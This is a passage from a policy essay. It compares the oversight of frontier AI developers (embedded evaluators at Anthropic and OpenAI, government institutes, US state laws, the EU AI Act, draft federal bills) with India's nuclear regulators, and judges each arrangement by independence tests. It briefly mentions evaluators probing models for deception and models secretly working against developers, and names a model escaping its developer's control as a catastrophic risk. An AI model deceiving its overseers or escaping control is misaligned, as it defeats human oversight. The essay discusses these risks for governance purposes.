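Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank examiner has a legal right to inspect the bank's records and comes from an agency that can order the bank to change.

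The first large test of the redaction rules came three weeks later, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase.

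Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe the kinds of missing evidence in a table. Readers at least know where the gaps are, which was rarely true of the Indian programme's safety reviews.

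On 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could provide neither the full report nor the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". By contrast, in 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission offered to share its advisers' doubts about the Detroit reactor with its oversight committee in Congress, in confidence. Anthropic is not a British company, and Parliament does not oversee it as Congress oversaw the Commission, but the refusal shows how little a legislature can learn from a private agreement between a developer and its evaluator.

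OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders the same kind of access that employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's access in unusual detail and states that this access is "not comparable" to that of employees.

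Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. Transluce's staff can see the models' raw reasoning and transcripts from earlier tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

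Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved. Transluce is allowed to say publicly which of its requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

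Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. In its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Under a further condition, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

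Goodfire is less independent than METR. It studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down. METR can set its own priorities within one very large training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

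Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They are right that it falls short, but no law forced OpenAI to admit any assessors, and the ones it chose are capable.

OpenAI can delay publication of assessors' findings as well as redact them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Security researchers accept similar delays because publishing a weakness immediately would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns how carefully the company works, since nobody can exploit such a finding.

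At both companies, the evaluators can publish a warning, but the company decides whether to release the model. In this respect the evaluators have less power than the DAE-SRC, whose clearance Dhruva needed before it could load fuel or go critical. But the DAE-SRC had no comparable right to publish its findings.

### Government testers in departments that promote AI

Lists of AI safety institutes often include the same four public bodies. Each belongs, or has belonged, to a department that also promotes AI. Only the European body can give a developer binding orders.

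The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute and giving it a new mandate. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for national security risks and act as the industry's main contact in government. The department also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The mandate therefore combined safety work (testing models) with promotion (opposing foreign rules on behalf of American companies).

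The department made this change without an act of Congress. As with the 2000 memorandum on BARC, an official above the safety body could redefine its job. The body's leadership has also been unsettled. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become its director.

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the strongest technical staff of any public body in this field. It tests models and publishes research, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel developers to cooperate. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A nuclear power station's operator could not have refused an AERB inspection.

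The institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also worked to attract AI companies to Britain. In February 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. There is no evidence that the partnership softened the institute's tests of Claude. But a minister who wants both an honest test and a good relationship with the company has a much milder form of the same conflict as the Secretary of the DAE, milder because the British government does not build the models.

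India's AI Safety Institute is the youngest and least developed of the four. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and research institutions. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which also funds computing power, start-ups and Indian language models. The institute can do research and advise on standards, but it has no power to license or inspect. It resembles the old atomic energy programme more than the other three do, because one ministry finances new models and also oversees the researchers who study their safety. These models are far less dangerous than a reactor, and so far they are well behind the frontier.

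The European AI Office, unlike the other three, enforces a law. The European Commission set it up in 2024 within its directorate for digital technology, which also supports computing centres for European AI companies. The office has its own units for safety and for compliance, but the directorate's leaders are also responsible for promotion. Regulation and promotion are therefore only partly separated, with different staff under the same leadership, as in the US Atomic Energy Commission after 1961.

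### What the laws require

American law on frontier AI comes mostly from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek fines.

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its own published framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. Anthropic complies partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and not only through the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law does not necessarily enforce all of Anthropic's promises.

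New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the business news site The Paypers, reports that the act covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The fine for a first violation is up to one million dollars, which any covered developer takes in within eighteen hours. As with reactors in India, an official's power to stop the activity matters more than the fine, and neither New York nor California requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

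Illinois goes further on checking. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor required by law is in a stronger position than an invited evaluator, because the company cannot refuse the audit. How much stronger will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone acts on a bad report. In India, auditors found many problems with the AERB in 2012, and the government did not fix most of the legal ones for over a decade.

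The EU AI Act gives public officials the most power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice.

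This is real regulation, but unlike a reactor operator, a developer does not need the regulator's approval before releasing a model. The AI Office has to notice a problem and then act, perhaps after millions of people have started using the model. Even if the model were withdrawn from Europe, the developer could still use it elsewhere, including in its own research.

### The six tests applied to AI

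The table uses the CAG's four criteria and the two further tests on appeals and inspection. The column on government testers covers the American, British and Indian institutes. The European AI Office appears under legal duties because it enforces the AI Act.

| Test | Company's own review | Embedded evaluators | Government testers | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Failed: the developer writes the rules and judges its own compliance | Mostly passed: outside organisations do the checking, though some have commercial ties to developers | Partly passed: the institutes do not build models, but their mandates or parent bodies include promotion | Passed for state attorneys general; partly passed for the AI Office |
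| Secure terms | Failed: safety staff are employees | Failed: the work rests on agreements, some lasting only weeks or months | Failed: ministers or officials can change the institutes' mandates | Mostly passed: the duties are in statute |
| Own budget and staff | Failed: the company provides both | Partly passed: METR and Transluce take no payment, but developers supply computing and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Partly passed: the institutes have their own experts but get their money through a department | Partly passed: the money is public, but the AI Office shares a budget with promotional work |
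| A superior without conflicting duties | Mostly failed: staff answer to the chief executive, though OpenAI has a separate board committee | Passed: evaluators answer to their own organisations | Failed: the departments in charge also promote AI | Passed for elected attorneys general; failed for the AI Office |
| Who decides appeals | Failed: executives or the board | Failed: at OpenAI, its executives and then a committee of its foundation's board | Does not apply: the institutes make no binding decisions | Passed: the courts |
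| Which facilities the regulator may inspect | Passed on paper: all the company's models | Partly passed: whatever the developer agrees to show | Mostly failed: models that developers volunteer | Partly passed: the AI Office can evaluate models, while the states rely mainly on documents and reports |

The people with the best access to frontier models are the least independent of the developers. A company's own safety staff can in principle examine every model, including unfinished ones, but the company employs them. California's attorney general is independent of the developers but receives mostly documents they have written. METR comes closest to having both access and independence, but it cannot order developers to do anything.

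A pass in the last column also means less than it appears to, because the tests measure independence and not strength.

### Who could block a model under the American proposals

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. But much of the recent argument has been about a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in confidence before Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

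Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over a billion dollars in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess each developer and report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of finding it. To block the model, the government would have to persuade a judge in Washington, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains.

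By the six tests, the draft's best feature is that it gives the decision to a judge, because a court has no AI industry to promote. The evaluators' independence is less secure. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rule prevents developers from buying a favourable result outright, but an evaluator who wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators would also not need a licence, and they would report to a department whose main job is to help American business.

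The larger difficulty is the burden of proof. Someone who wants to run a reactor must show that it is safe, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to show that a model was about to cause a catastrophe. The company's explanation for changing its policy in February makes this look very hard. If tests of biological risk cannot establish that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, a licensing authority could refuse to license it, but a court applying the draft would have to allow it.

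Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If he is right, the government would have more scope to stop a model under the FRONTIER Act than under the draft.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, the company said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Gold (*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026) described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for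 caution that was suddenly on the defensive.

Six weeks later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a stronger proposal, a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. The law would let the government block risky training, whereas the October draft concerned release and use. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

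Blocking training would matter because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. It might escape its developer's control, or a thief might copy it. Nuclear regulators review a reactor before it loads fuel, rather than waiting until it sells electricity, for a similar reason. But training is harder to inspect than a finished model, so officials would need access at least as deep as METR's and a legal right to keep that access.

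The essay is, by its own description, an early outline. It would matter greatly whether the power to block went to the Department of Commerce, a new agency or a court. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's warning that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. The Democrats who take over Congress in January have shown interest in a bill, but President Trump, who could veto one, has generally opposed strong regulation.

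## The argument from India to AI, premise by premise

The Indian record can support an argument that outsiders should oversee frontier AI developers. It has four premises:

1. A body that succeeds by building something has a reason to judge its safety leniently.
2. In India, this weakened the oversight of nuclear safety.
3. A separate regulator does better.
4. AI developers resemble the DAE in the respects that matter.

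If all four premises are true, people outside the developers should oversee frontier AI. But each premise is a matter of degree, so the argument is only as strong as the weakest one. The conclusion leaves open whether the overseers should be civil servants, private auditors or judges, so some opponents of a government AI regulator could accept it.

American policy, by contrast, currently leans toward self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach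 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the policy as self-regulation. The auditor adds an outside check, but its findings go to the board of the company it audits.

### Why a builder may judge too leniently

Builders don't want accidents, but they bear only part of the cost when one happens. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars has a model ready to sell. Another month of testing would cost it 50 million dollars and have one chance in 10,000 of preventing a disaster that would cost the world a trillion dollars. The testing is worth 100 million dollars to the world, twice its price. But the company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so the testing is worth at most 10 million dollars to them, and they would do better to launch.

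David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks it is developers' job to ensure that AI is safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's argument that product liability and market pressure already give companies enough reason to be careful, so there is no need for an approval process. The EU is strengthening liability too. From 9 December 2026 it will treat software as a product under strict liability, so a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took care.

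Liability helps, but the calculation above already assumes that courts make the company pay everything it has, and in practice they make companies pay much less. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most American injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, and that only about half of the compensation reaches the victims. Nuclear law often limits what an operator owes, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

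Ball would even protect developers from some lawsuits. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks developers who accept outside oversight deserve similar protection when customers misuse their models. So two prominent opponents of a central AI regulator disagree about whether liability can replace one. But Ball also writes that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harm they cause, which comes close to granting the premise.

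The premise describes the incentives correctly, and it applies to officials as well as shareholders, since the Secretary of the DAE would not personally pay for an accident. But it doesn't show how often people give in to those incentives. Bhabha, for example, refused to save money on the monitoring laboratory at Tarapur.

### How far the Indian record supports the argument

Two episodes show the conflict between promotion and regulation. At Kalpakkam in 2003, BARC's managers kept a plant running after a safety committee recommended shutting it. After the dome collapsed at Kaiga in 1994, according to Gopalakrishnan, the head of the department responsible for it asked the AERB to withdraw its independent inquiry. The long backlog of safety recommendations is further evidence of the conflict, though shortages of money and staff may explain part of it.

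The rest of the record fits the premise less well. The AERB kept up its inspections best at the DAE's own power stations, and NPCIL obeyed even the AERB's expensive shutdown orders.

The conflict of interest therefore weakened oversight in particular disputes, when someone senior wanted to continue and the safety staff did not. Nobody has shown that it made India's reactors less safe overall. The narrower finding is still useful for AI, because self-review is most likely to fail when a safety team and a chief executive disagree.

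### Whether a separate regulator does better

The best evidence for separating regulation from promotion comes from the United States and Japan. The NRC required precautions that might have prevented the Fukushima accident, and Japan's regulator probably became more willing to refuse approvals once it was no longer part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the NRC did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and Fukushima would have made Japanese officials more cautious even without the separation.

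Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw a very different lesson from the American case in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They argue that a country facing a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs clear, centralised rules that encourage commercial development. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies into nuclear power under one federal regulator, the US Atomic Energy Commission. They credit this framework with helping America innovate and lead safely for generations.

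They have a good point about one regulator, because companies would rather deal with one set of rules than with fifty. But a single regulator doesn't also have to be a promoter. The US Atomic Energy Commission held both roles for only the first twenty years of their framework, which included the disputes over the Detroit reactor and the cooling tests. The NRC, also a single federal regulator, has run the safety side for most of the framework's history. Their example therefore supports central rules much better than it supports combining promotion with regulation.

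A commentary on the technology site OODAloop treats the same agency as a warning. It argues against a plan for the government to own AI infrastructure and private companies to operate it, and argues instead for light regulation and demand-driven experiments. Its objection is to government ownership, but a government can regulate data centres without owning any.

International bodies are a harder case. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI policy can learn from the IAEA, which has promoted nuclear technology and tried to control it since 1957. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI agency that, like the IAEA, would have two tasks: sharing research and access to AI, and checking that countries regulate it properly.

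This makes sense because an international agency usually can't force countries to join, and access to the technology gives them a reason to accept inspectors. A national regulator doesn't need to offer anything, since the law can require companies to admit its inspectors. The bargain also has risks. Two of the studies that Law and Ho cite examine links between peaceful nuclear cooperation and the spread of weapons. And the IAEA doesn't own the reactors it inspects, so its conflict of interest was never as direct as the DAE's.

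A government can also reverse the separation of promotion from regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 let a White House budget office oversee the NRC's rule-making and directed the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. The institute argues that both departments have reasons to want AI, which needs electricity, adopted quickly.

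A separate regulator is probably more willing to refuse approval. Whether this makes people safer depends on its staff, its powers and how long politicians go without interfering.

### How closely AI developers resemble the DAE

Many people distrust comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, think the two are too different for the nuclear model to suit AI well. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, is more open to the comparison but warns that history offers lessons rather than plans to copy.

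Most of this debate concerns weapons, treaties and the IAEA. Hatz found that studies of domestic safety regulation are a relatively new part of the literature. The argument from India requires only that the relation between the people who build AI and the people who judge its safety be similar to the one in India's nuclear programme. AI doesn't have to be like a bomb, or even much like a reactor. Hatz also observes that a precedent doesn't have to resemble AI as closely to serve as a caution as it does to serve as a model, though she reports other scholars' warning about relying on a single case. The useful question about each difference is therefore whether it weakens or strengthens the builder's conflict of interest.

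Competition makes the conflict between promotion and safety stronger for AI developers. The DAE had a legal monopoly, so when Narora shut down, it lost electricity and some prestige, but no rival could take its customers. An AI developer that delays a release by three months may lose customers permanently. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

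Competition also provides a reason for outside oversight that India never had. A careful company that wants to slow down may be unable to stay competitive unless its rivals must slow down too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that only a law can make every company comply. Sacks replied in September that the leading companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and that they had no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping the agreement, and none would let a competitor do the checking.

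On the other hand, competition among AI developers lets a researcher who distrusts one of them resign and join a rival. An Indian reactor engineer who distrusted the DAE could hardly build reactors for anyone else in the country.

Legal power is a bigger difference. The DAE outranked its regulator and could narrow the regulator's authority with a memorandum. No AI company can do this to a government agency, so outside the company the danger is regulatory capture rather than subordination. Developers are well placed to capture a regulator because they are rich, they know more than the officials do, and they can propose legislation, as Anthropic did when it drafted a bill for Congress. Having the regulator report to someone other than the DAE would have removed much of what was wrong in India, but a similar change would not be enough to protect an AI regulator from companies it relied on for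 information.

Secrecy in the two cases looks similar from outside but has a different legal basis. In India, the Atomic Energy Act allowed it. AI developers keep secrets mainly to protect their business, and they also publish a good deal about their models. A legislature could require them to show officials everything without first repealing a secrets law. But the most important work is often on models the public has never seen. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If so, outsiders have learned about it from leaks to journalists. Governments may also classify this work as models become more useful in war and espionage, which would make the secrecy much more like India's.

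The shortage of outside experts was the best excuse for in-house review in India in the 1960s, but it is a weaker one for AI. Even Ball, who doubts that governments can regulate AI well, concedes that the British and American safety institutes have by most accounts hired able people. Universities and nonprofits employ others. But while engineers in many countries understood heavy-water reactors, only a developer's staff know exactly how they trained their latest model and what went wrong along the way. Outside experts therefore also need access, which the AERB could demand at power stations but METR has to negotiate.

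A nuclear regulator's pace is the feature that would suit AI least. A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades with few large changes. The AERB sometimes needed more than eight years to finish one safety document, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier, but by 2026 did most of the programming at the largest developers.

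California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, at about the same time that OpenAI released o1, which gained its ability largely from new training methods and from time to "think" before answering (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

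This is a strong argument against detailed rulebooks but a much weaker one for self-review, because the developers' own staff can't keep up either, as Anthropic found with its long trial of biological risk.

Failures are also harder to see in AI. A radiation monitor gives a reading, and a collapsed dome is obvious to everyone on the site, but a model that could help someone make a weapon may look normal to millions of users. Biber's research suggests that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure, and if companies behave similarly, AI safety will suffer more than reactor safety did. AI is easier to test, because people can run a model thousands of times without hurting anyone, whereas no one would melt down a power station to study it. But the tests may not settle whether a model is safe, and AI has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl to convince doubters. Röhrlich makes a similar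 point about Hiroshima, though she thinks it too simple to say that the bombing alone persuaded leaders to limit nuclear weapons.

Some critics doubt that any regulator could find the dangerous work. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin distinguishes the use of AI, which he thinks governments can regulate, from its development, which goes on in dozens of countries using published knowledge and computers that anyone can buy. Belfield disagrees about frontier AI because he expects the largest training runs to need enormous data centres, perhaps with the power demand of a city of a million people by 2030, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. He adds that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three firms, fewer than make most sensitive nuclear goods.

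Both may be right, since Koonin is describing AI research in general and Belfield the most expensive part of it. Belfield admits that his case would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power developers need. For now, an inspector could find the frontier developers as easily as the AERB could find a power station, but might have much more trouble finding those who copy their work a year later.

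### Whether the DAE was more like a company or a ministry

The DAE resembled both, so the wrong comparison is easy to draw. Through BARC it designed and ran plants, much as a developer trains and runs models. After 2000, BARC's director set up the committees that judged BARC's safety, an arrangement close to a safety team working under a developer's chief executive.

But the DAE was also the department above the AERB. In that role, its closest modern equivalent is a government department that promotes AI and also houses the people who test it, such as the US Department of Commerce or India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. These departments can redefine their testers' job without asking the legislature, as the DAE did in 2000. The likeness is looser because they don't build frontier models themselves, so any fault their testers find in one is in a company's product rather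 than their own.

The Indian record therefore counts against leaving safety decisions to developers, and also against giving them to a department whose main job is to help the industry grow. Moving oversight from Anthropic or OpenAI to the Commerce Department would be a limited improvement, similar to replacing BARC's internal committees with the AERB.

The fourth premise is true enough for this argument. AI developers share the DAE's conflict of interest, and competition makes theirs worse. But they don't have the DAE's legal power over regulators, and their technology changes much faster, so the DAE's history is a better guide to who should oversee AI developers than to how that oversight should work.

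### The case against a central AI regulator

Ball makes the fullest case against giving this oversight to a single government agency. He starts from public choice economics, which treats regulators as people with their own careers and interests. Even without corruption, officials who oversee a complicated industry tend to defer to the companies, because the companies know more.

Yet Ball worries at least as much about other lobbies. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, who together have great political influence. A central regulator would give all of them one office to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

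His other objections are practical. Overseeing AI will probably require using AI, but governments are slow to adopt new technology. They also underfund agencies they claim to support. For example, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had bipartisan backing, but it used old computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

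Ball proposes private oversight bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. A developer could choose which body to join, or join none. If it joined one and met its standards, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its products. He thinks competition would improve regulation as it improves other services, and he includes safeguards to stop the bodies from competing to be lenient.

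The Indian record supports some of this. The AERB waited years for staff it had asked for, and it relied on BARC for technical advice. But India also shows the danger of too much trust. NPCIL's chief engineer was proud that the regulator and the operators belonged to one fraternity, while work on old safety recommendations remained unfinished. A private body that needs developers to choose it would find it even harder to confront them. A narrow law would also give the lobbyists much less to ask for. Amodei, for example, would limit the government's blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

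The private bodies Ball proposes would still be outside the developers. He rejects a government monopoly on oversight but doesn't defend self-review. A government office would also have to authorise the private bodies, which again raises the question of whether that office should belong to a department that promotes AI.

When Amodei published his plan for a law on 30 November 2026, Sacks made a different charge, calling it "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies want rules that they can afford and start-ups can't. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a company with a single family of models can easily bear but the many small firms that build custom models cannot. This differs somewhat from the capture that critics alleged in India, though one can lead to the other.

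The charge is strongest against a law that sets a fixed threshold of computing power. In October, Sacks complained that a draft written by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure. As computing gets cheaper, a small firm could easily cross that threshold. But Sacks wrote in the same post that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

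Ball and Ramakrishnan have suggested a law that would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of a particular model. It would cover perhaps five to ten American firms and spare start-ups. VandeHei and Allen mention safety advocates who worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and such a law would not fully address that concern. A legislature may have to choose between covering those models and protecting small firms.

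Even with a good threshold, the companies would still want to write the rules. People who favour regulation also worry about this. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Self-review doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the companies complete control over the rules.

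### The case for an independent licensing body

The campaign group ControlAI wants an AI regulator similar to the NRC. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes to turn America's AI safety institute into an independent agency by statute. The president would nominate commissioners from both parties, and the Senate would confirm them to staggered terms. Developers would need a licence to train a large model, data centres would need one to run large amounts of computing, and firms would need one to build applications on a licensed model. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

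By the tests India's auditors used, ControlAI's proposal is far better than either the 1983 order or the SHANTI Act. Staggered terms make it harder for one president to replace everyone at once, and the agency would have power as well as independence. Its funding is less secure, because ControlAI suggests charging fees to the companies the agency regulates. Many regulators are funded this way, and compulsory fees are much safer than voluntary ones, but a regulator that depends on a few large developers may not want them to shrink.

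ControlAI also says, in a footnote, that Congress might keep the agency in the Department of Commerce or put it in another department such as Energy. Either choice would lose much of the proposal's value, because both departments also do promotional work. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the comparison between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly but still sees a use for the surviving institutions of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's laboratories could help test models, but India's experience suggests that they should advise the regulator and not be in charge of it.

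ControlAI's proposal goes well beyond separating regulation from promotion. It would also forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and AI that improves other AI. Developers already use their models to write most of their code, so a strict version of the second ban would stop a large part of their present work. Someone can think these bans unwise and still want an independent licensing body, because the choice of regulator is separate from the choice of rules.

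Belfield describes a more gradual route. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs. Later, like nuclear plant operators, they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually approve training and release separately. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is probably the most useful thing AI regulation could borrow from nuclear power.

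Some developers have asked for outside control. Altman once suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). Amodei prefers the Federal Aviation Administration as a model, with compulsory tests and government power to block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Sacks suspects that companies ask for regulation because they hope to shape it. Some may, but that doesn't make the request wrong.

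### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a developer's own tests find, seven days before a planned launch, that a new model gives amateurs real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The result is credible but not certain. Customers are waiting, and a rival will launch next month. The table shows how the result would be handled under four arrangements. For the board modelled on the AERB of 1983, the developer's chief executive is assumed to also chair the commission above the board, as the DAE's Secretary does in India.

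| Arrangement | Who learns of it before launch | Who can stop the launch | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-review | The safety team and its managers | The chief executive or the company's board | Nobody outside the company |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator too, if the test falls within its agreed scope | Still only the company | The company's executives, or a board committee where one exists |
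| Board like the AERB of 1983 | The board, which must review the results | The board, by withholding its approval | The commission, whose decision is final |
| Separate statutory regulator | The regulator, because the law requires the developer to report | The regulator, by refusing authorisation | A court or tribunal |

Under self-review, the developer's framework may call for stronger safeguards before launch. But the chief executive can decide that the result doesn't quite meet the threshold, or the board can change the framework. California would require the company to publish the change and its reasons. An employee who disagreed could report to the authorities as a whistleblower, but would have a week to do so and might lose their career. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could halt the release if someone told it in time.

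An embedded evaluator makes it harder to hide the result. Executives who know an outsider has seen it may be more careful, and at OpenAI the evaluator could take it to the safety committee. But the evaluator can't stop the launch, and the right to publish is of little use within seven days if the developer may first read the report and ask for redactions or a delay.

A board like the AERB could stop it at first by withholding approval until satisfied with the results. The developer could then appeal to the commission, which its own chief executive would chair. If the board belonged to the Department of Commerce instead, the appeal might go to a Secretary who had not built the model but wanted American companies to lead the world. The board might still win, as the AERB did over Kaiga, but that would depend on its superiors choosing not to overrule it.

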